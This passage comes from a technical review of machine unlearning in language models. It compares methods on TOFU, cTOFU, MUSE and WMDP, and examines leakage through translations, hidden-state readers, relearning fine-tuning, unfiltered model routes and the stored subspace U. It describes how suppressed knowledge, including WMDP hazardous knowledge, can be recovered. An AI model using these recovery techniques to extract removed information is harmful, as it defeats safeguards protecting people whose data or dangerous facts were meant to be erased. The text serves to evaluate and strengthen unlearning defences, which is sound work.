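D grows whether the unlearned model does better or worse than the reference on the forget questions. Maximizing the forget loss therefore fails, because the retrained reference still gives plausible answers some probability, and a model trained to make them nearly impossible ends up far from the reference. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026) reports the following results for Llama 3 on TOFU's 10% forget set. The last column follows from the formula with n = 400.

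| Method | Utility | Forget quality (p) | Largest gap (D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.62 | 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.29 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 1.4 × 10⁻²² | 0.36 |
| Gradient difference | 0.59 | 2.8 × 10⁻²⁵ | 0.38 |
| NPO | 0.23 | 0.029 | 0.10 |
| FLAT | 0.61 | 0.084 | 0.09 |
| UNLEARN | 0.60 | 0.257 | 0.07 |

Gradient ascent destroyed the model's utility and left it further from the reference than it was before unlearning. The same happened with Mixtral, but not with Aya 23. Gradient difference preserved most of Llama 3's utility but left it even further from the reference, so good answers on the retain set don't indicate that the model has forgotten correctly.

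Lizzo and Heck's UNLEARN was the only method to exceed their limit of 0.1. FLAT fell short, but its D is close to UNLEARN's. Forget quality is a p-value, so it also depends heavily on the number of questions. GUARD-IT's forget quality of 0.0014 on TOFU's 5% set, which has 200 questions, corresponds to a D of about 0.19. On the 1% set, which has 40 questions, the same D would give a p-value of roughly 0.45 and pass easily. GUARD-IT's much better results on the 1% set may therefore be partly due to the smaller sample. Papers would be easier to compare if they also reported D.

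Mahmood and colleagues report the closest match so far. For Llama-2-7B-Chat on the 10% set, they report a forget quality of 0.99 and a utility of 0.62, equal to the reference's. Their method passes this test on both measures, at least for questions in TOFU's own wording. However, they ran each model only once and took the competing methods' numbers from an earlier paper.

### Other wordings, languages and scripts

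A model may reveal the same fact in response to a paraphrase, a translation or an indirect question. Lizzo and Heck call each of these an access path, and they test translation thoroughly. Their dataset, cTOFU, has the TOFU questions in English, Spanish, Italian, Hindi and Chinese, with the last two also in Latin letters. Bilingual reviewers checked 400 translations per language and accepted 93% to 99% of them. Lizzo and Heck then unlearned the facts in one language with UNLEARN, which subtracts a low-rank matrix from each layer's weights, and tested the model in the other languages.

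The table shows forget quality for Llama 3, with the approximate gap D in brackets. Before unlearning, D was between 0.26 and 0.31 in all five rows.

| Test questions | Unlearned in English | Unlearned in Hindi |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.257 (0.07) | 0.0017 (0.13) |
| Spanish | 0.197 (0.08) | 0.00004 (0.16) |
| Italian | 0.249 (0.07) | 0.0000009 (0.19) |
| Hindi, native script | 0.040 (0.10) | 0.154 (0.08) |
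| Hindi, Latin letters | 0.174 (0.08) | 0.090 (0.09) |

Unlearning in English carried over to every version except Hindi in its native script. It did carry over to the same Hindi words in Latin letters, so the script seems to matter more than the language. Unlearning in Hindi passed the test only in native-script Hindi, and for Italian it closed less than half of the original gap.

The failure from English to Hindi is narrow, and remaining knowledge may not fully explain it. Unlearning in English reduced utility in native-script Hindi from 0.41 to 0.28 but hardly changed utility in English. Such damage can also move a model away from the reference, and a p-value does not distinguish it from remaining knowledge. To distinguish them, one has to check whether the model answers correctly more or less often than the reference. For Mixtral in Chinese, the results provide almost no evidence about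 forgetting, because the original model's utility in that language was only 0.05.

Lizzo and Heck also compared the parts of the weights that carry the task in each language and found that they overlap considerably. Removing the shared part caused forgetting in all languages, whereas removing a language-specific remainder mainly affected that language. For a run-time filter, this suggests collecting activations for the forget set in several languages. The matrix H then needs a separate mean for each language, or the leading components will mostly represent which language the text is in.

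A filter built from English text will probably transfer less well to other languages near the output than in the middle layers, because hidden states near the output largely reflect the next word, which differs between languages. NSPU's experiments do not test this.

cTOFU covers translations but not paraphrases. To test those, one would reword each forget question several times, keep the rewordings out of H, and put them to both the filtered model and the retrained reference. Without the reference, as in NSPU's own paraphrase test, it is hard to know how many correct answers to expect from guessing.

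### Reading the answer from the hidden states

A model's hidden states can still contain an answer that the model no longer gives. One can test for this by freezing the unlearned model, training a probe on one layer's hidden states for part of the forget set, and testing the probe on the rest. If it recovers more held-out answers than the same kind of probe does on a reference model retrained without the forget set, the knowledge is still there.

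The filter's position limits what this test can show. NSPU leaves the hidden states unchanged at every layer before the filter, which is almost the entire network, so a probe will do as well there as it would without the filter.

#### How outputs and hidden states come apart

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Do LLMs Really Forget?* why blocking the output is not enough. The output matrix W converts the last hidden state into one score per token. If moving the hidden state along a unit vector v raises all scores by the same amount, the probabilities stay the same, because they depend only on differences between scores. In practice the amounts vary a little, and ε is the largest deviation of any entry of Wv from a common value, chosen to make ε as small as possible.

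Let S be the sensitive content, R the hidden state, C the text so far and Z the next token. Suppose that S determines an average position μ_S along v, and that R varies around it with Gaussian noise of variance τ². Under further independence assumptions, Reisizadeh and colleagues prove that

I(S; Z | C) ≤ ε² Var(μ_S)

I(S; R) ≥ ½ log(1 + N(μ_S)/τ²)

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, and N is entropy power, a measure of spread that equals the variance for a Gaussian. For example, if μ_S is Gaussian with variance 4, τ² is 1 and ε is 0.01, the next token carries at most 0.0004 nats of information about S, whereas the hidden state carries at least 0.80. A nat is about 1.44 bits.

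The second bound guarantees nothing if S has only finitely many possible values, such as a list of birthplaces, because N(μ_S) is then zero. The basic argument still holds without the bound, because an output matrix that maps a direction to zero does not remove what the hidden state contains along it.

#### What a trained reader recovers

To measure the leakage, Reisizadeh and colleagues trained a separate decoder for each layer. Each decoder starts as a copy of the model's output matrix and is trained on 80% of the forget questions to produce the answers token by token from that layer's hidden states. One MUSE-News question was about the year of a certain party, which was 2005. After unlearning with three different methods, Llama2-7B output 2004, 2001 or 2000. The decoder at layer 28, three layers before the end, produced 2005 all three times.

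On all three of their benchmarks, readers recovered more from the hidden states of most unlearned models than appeared in the models' answers. The evidence would be stronger if the readers were also tested on a model retrained without the forget set. If questions about the same author fall on both sides of the 80/20 split, a reader can learn about that author during its own training, and its score on the retrained model would measure how much this contributes.

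The result also depends on the kind of reader used. RMU, a method that pushes the hidden states for forget text towards a random vector, had looked safe when experimenters used linear probes to choose among four answers. A method can defeat such a probe just by disturbing the ranking of the four options at one position. On WMDP-Bio, RMU had a lower multiple-choice score (31.2%) than SimNPO (41.6%) or NPO (42.5%), but the free-form reader recovered substantially more from RMU than from the other two.

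#### Linear and non-linear readers

This reader is apparently still linear in the hidden state, since it consists of an output matrix. Blocking every linear reader could still leave nonlinear ones. Suppose two coordinates remain after filtering, and they are (1, 1) or (−1, −1) when the answer is "Lisbon" and (1, −1) or (−1, 1) when it is "Porto". The mean is (0, 0) for both answers, so the coordinates meet LEACE's condition for linear erasure. But their product is 1 for Lisbon and −1 for Porto, which identifies the answer every time.

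Later layers can make use of this. With ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, a feed-forward network needs only four units to compute

ReLU(x + y) + ReLU(−x − y) − ReLU(x − y) − ReLU(y − x)

from the coordinates (x, y). The result is 2 for Lisbon and −2 for Porto. PCA and differences of means find directions, so neither would detect a fact stored in this form. A thorough test should therefore include a small non-linear network as a reader. It needs the retrained reference as a control even more than a linear reader does, because it can fit chance patterns in its training questions more easily.

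#### Training against the reader

Reisizadeh and colleagues propose a remedy called Probe-Adversarial Representation Suppression (PARS). During unlearning, it fits probes to several layers and trains the model's weights to increase the loss of even the best probes, alongside the usual forget and retain objectives. This added about two hours to a training run of one or two hours.

On MUSE-News, fine-tuning the unlearned models for 75 steps on a small part of the forget set raised the score for reproducing forgotten articles to 26.8 with PARS and 41.3 with SAM, a method designed to resist such fine-tuning. The score for knowledge of the articles' content was then 45.3 with PARS and 50.1 with SAM. PARS's scores are therefore 35% and 10% lower than SAM's, but the paper's text claims reductions of 61% and 19%.

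PARS is less effective on TOFU. After relearning, its score was 20.4, the same as NPO's. When the experimenters sampled 64 answers to each question, its leakage score was 73.7, not far below the original model's 84.3. On a membership-inference score, PARS reached −104.6, compared with −1.8 for the original model and −3.1 to −6.3 for the other methods. Reisizadeh and colleagues treat lower as better, but a retrained model is unlikely to score near −104.6. As with GUARD-IT, such an extreme value could reveal the forget set.

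#### Early traces in the output

Mahmood and colleagues look for suppressed knowledge with less computation. Their measure, EL10, summarises how much probability the model gives to the subject's name in the first few steps of its output. When a model rarely prints the name but EL10 is above 1, they call the result obfuscation, and when EL10 is below 1, they call it true erasure. Mistral-7B scored 0.02 and Llama-8B 0.07, while Qwen-8B scored 11 and Llama-3B 3.1.

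A high EL10 is a good warning that the model is only suppressing the name, but a low EL10 does not establish erasure. EL10 uses output probabilities, which can become small while the hidden states keep the information. The labels are also not fully consistent. In an ablation on Llama-8B, a version with an EL10 of 0.098 is labeled as obfuscation, even though that score is well below 1.

### Fine-tuning on part of the forget set

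Relearning tests can detect knowledge that may be missed both by questioning the model and by probing its activations. The experimenter divides the forget set into two parts, T and V, that share as little information as possible. After unlearning both, they fine-tune the model on T and measure its accuracy on V. Since T does not contain the facts in V, the model must still have had those facts if its accuracy on V recovers.

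Gradient ascent fails this test. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, gradient ascent reduced Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on WMDP-Cyber from 57.6% to 25.1%, which is chance level. Fine-tuning on T, 80% of the forget set, then brought accuracy on V back to 57.0%.

#### Why the top components recover first

The experimenters tracked where the change and the recovery happened. Let h_o be a hidden state in the original model, h_u the same state after unlearning and h_r the same state after relearning. For principal component v_k of the forget set,

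recovery_k = (h_u − h_r)ᵀv_k / (h_u − h_o)ᵀv_k

which is 1 if relearning completely reverses the change and 0 if it reverses nothing. Unlearning changed the hidden states mostly along the leading components, and recovery there was often above 90%. It was much lower along the components with little variance. The pattern appeared with all the unlearning losses they tried, and with small trainable additions to the weights as well as full fine-tuning.

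A theorem in the paper links recovery to variance. In a linear approximation of training, each relearning step undoes a fraction cσ_k² of the change that remains along component k, where σ_k² is the component's variance and c is a constant. After s steps, the part that remains is about exp(−cσ_k²s), so

recovery_k ≈ 1 − exp(−cσ_k²s)

If the attacker stops when a leading component has recovered 90%, a component with a hundredth of its variance will have recovered only 2.3%. It would need a hundred times as many steps in total to reach 90%.

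The approximation assumes that training changes every direction equally easily and that T and V have the same main directions. For attacks with many steps, the paper adds that low-variance components differ between samples, so their gradients mostly cancel within a batch. The cancellation makes recovery harder but not impossible, because a larger batch strengthens any signal the samples share.

#### Minor Component Unlearning

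Minor Component Unlearning (MCU) uses this result to choose the directions in which training should change the hidden states. Before computing the unlearning loss, it subtracts from the hidden states their components along the mean and the top K − 1 principal components. The loss depends only on what is left, so it does little to push training toward changing the directions that recover fastest. The model runs without any projection.

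The main version combines MCU with two other techniques. MLP Breaking trains feed-forward outputs to lie at right angles to their original values, and CIR removes dominant components from the weight updates. A rank-matched comparison on WMDP-Cyber varied only the 32 directions left out of the loss:

| Directions left out of the loss | Accuracy before relearning | Accuracy after | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
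| None | 20.2% | 37.2% | 17.0 |
| Mean and top 31 components | 25.9% | 31.6% | 5.7 |
| Components 33 to 64 | 19.6% | 36.9% | 17.4 |
| 32 random directions | 19.9% | 37.6% | 17.7 |

Leaving out middle or random directions made almost no difference, so the benefit comes from the leading ones. The gaps between accuracy before and after relearning exaggerate this benefit, because accuracy started about six points higher with the top directions left out, which accounts for roughly half of the difference in the gaps. Accuracy after relearning is the better measure, and it was 5 to 6 points lower with the top directions left out. The paper also compares checkpoints with nearly equal starting accuracy (23.6% and 23.9%), where relearning raised accuracy to 38.9% without MCU and 32.6% with it.

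Without CIR, MCU helped little, with accuracy after relearning at 52.0%, compared with 55.8% for MLP Breaking alone. Replacing MCU with sharpness-aware training, which favours weights around which the loss changes slowly, gave a better result on WMDP-Cyber (28.5% after relearning) but a worse one on WMDP-Bio (31.4%, compared with 26.4% for MCU).

The evidence for the paper's claim that the mean direction is critical is mixed. On WMDP-Cyber, leaving the mean direction in the loss increased the gap from 5.7 to 9.4, but accuracy after relearning hardly changed (31.7% instead of 31.6%). On WMDP-Bio, accuracy after relearning rose from 26.4% to 35.4%, which was worse than not using MCU. An uncentred SVD gave 31.1% on WMDP-Cyber and 29.2% on WMDP-Bio. Some of these differences could be chance, because they are based on single values without error bars, and accuracy after relearning on WMDP-Bio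 also dropped from 36.7% to 24.3% when K rose from 2 to 4.

#### What this means for a run-time filter

MCU trains the model's weights, so its results apply to a filter only by analogy. A filter built from the top principal components removes the directions along which trained changes were easiest to reverse. But fine-tuning cannot reverse the filter in the same way, because the filter does not change the weights.

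If the attacker fine-tunes the model with the filter in place, the gradient passes through the same matrix I − αUUᵀ on its way back to earlier layers. At α = 1, the filter blocks all of the gradient along U, so training cannot rebuild that component directly. Training can still teach the model to express the answer along other directions, and this may not take much data because the weights still hold the knowledge. At α = 0.01, 99% of the gradient along U gets through, and a slightly larger component along U is enough to cancel the filter's effect. Srivasthav P and colleagues report no relearning test for NSPU, but an experimenter could run one by keeping the filter fixed and training the weights.

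A method from 2025 might seem to be a counterexample, because it too relies on projecting hidden states. *Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection* (2025) places projections of the form I − QᵀQ at selected layers. Instead of taking the directions from PCA, it trains Q to minimise

−L(unlearn) + 1.2 L(retain)

where L is the usual prediction loss. Even if such a projection resisted relearning well, that would not contradict the theorem, because the loss can favour directions with little variance. It would be evidence that a projection can be robust, but not one built from the top principal components. Comparing Q with the principal components of the same activations would show how far the two choices differ. The first term also rewards an ever higher loss on the forget set, as gradient ascent does, so the method needs the comparison with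 a retrained reference too.

### Running the model without the filter

Because the filter leaves the original weights unchanged, the operator should test the whole system that serves the model. A backup, a second interface, or a quantized copy that runs without the filter would expose all the knowledge the filter is meant to block. The operator can check for this by asking the forget questions through every route that reaches the weights and comparing the answers.

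How well a filter protects facts in an open-weight model depends on when the model learned them. If they were in the pretraining data of a public Llama model, anyone can download the original, so the filter only keeps the facts out of answers from one company's service. If a company added the facts by fine-tuning its own private copy, controlling access to that copy is enough to protect them.

Some methods first apply a projection at run time, then train its effect into the weights. *Graph Propagated Projection Unlearning* (2026), which deals with image and audio classifiers, fine-tunes the last layers to avoid "mere output masking". For a forget feature h and a forget direction g, the loss is (hᵀg)², so training shrinks the component of h along g until the projection has almost nothing left to remove.

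Mahmood and colleagues take a similar approach with language models. Their run-time edit removes a hidden state's component along a subject-specific direction, but only when that component is unusually large. Whenever the edit acts, the system records the prompt, the refusal and the original answer. They then use these records to train an adapter, a small addition to the weights. The adapter makes the model refuse without the run-time edit, which can then be removed. But an adapter in a separate file is as easy to remove as a filter. Merging it into the weights solves that problem, but the merged model still has to pass a relearning test, which Mahmood and colleagues did not run.

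### What the stored directions may reveal

The filter requires the operator to store U, which comes from the forget set. Someone who obtains U and can run the model could test whether a text was in that set by computing

s = ‖Uᵀ(h − μ)‖² / ‖h − μ‖²

where h is the text's hidden state and μ an average hidden state. Under the 95% rule, the texts used to build U have about 95% of their combined variance inside the subspace. A text whose hidden state pointed in a random direction would score only about k/d. With a list of candidate names and some questions about each, an attacker might learn who had asked to be forgotten.

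U contains less information than the activations it comes from. It leaves out the singular values, and the operator can rotate its columns without changing the filter, so nobody can read individual samples from it. But the attack only requires checking a guess, and the subspace is enough for that. For a filter near the output, multiplying U by the output matrix would also show which words the filter affects most.

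Real texts share many directions, so texts outside the forget set will score well above k/d, and their scores may overlap with those of the forget texts. Because NSPU uses anonymised data, its subspace should reveal less about individuals, but it could still reveal what kinds of record the operator removed, such as employee numbers or encryption keys. NSPU's separation score cannot measure this leak because it uses only the model's losses. A direct test would compute s for the forget texts and for similar texts outside the set, then report how well s separates them.

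If the original model is public, an attacker may not need U, because comparing the service's token probabilities with the public model's would show which texts the filter changes most.

### Symptoms, causes and remedies

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions cause as much forgetting for the same damage | Any disturbance of this size has the same effect | Choose directions by contrast with retain text |
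| Low multiple-choice score, but empty or garbled answers | The edit is too strong | Lower the strength and report the share of valid answers |
| Forget answers less probable than in the retrained reference | Forgetting has overshot | Lower the strength until the two distributions match |
| Forgetting in one language or wording only | H covers too few versions of each question | Add translations and paraphrases, with a separate mean for each language |
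| A reader finds the answer in layers after the filter | The fact also lies outside U, or a later layer recomputes it | Filter at more layers, or train the weights against a reader |
| Fine-tuning on T restores V | The weights still hold the facts | Keep the weights private, or train changes into low-variance directions |
| One route to the model gives the original answers | That route bypasses the filter | Close the route, or merge a trained change into the weights |
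| Forget texts stand out when scored with U | The subspace fits those texts closely | Restrict access to U, lower k or use anonymised text |
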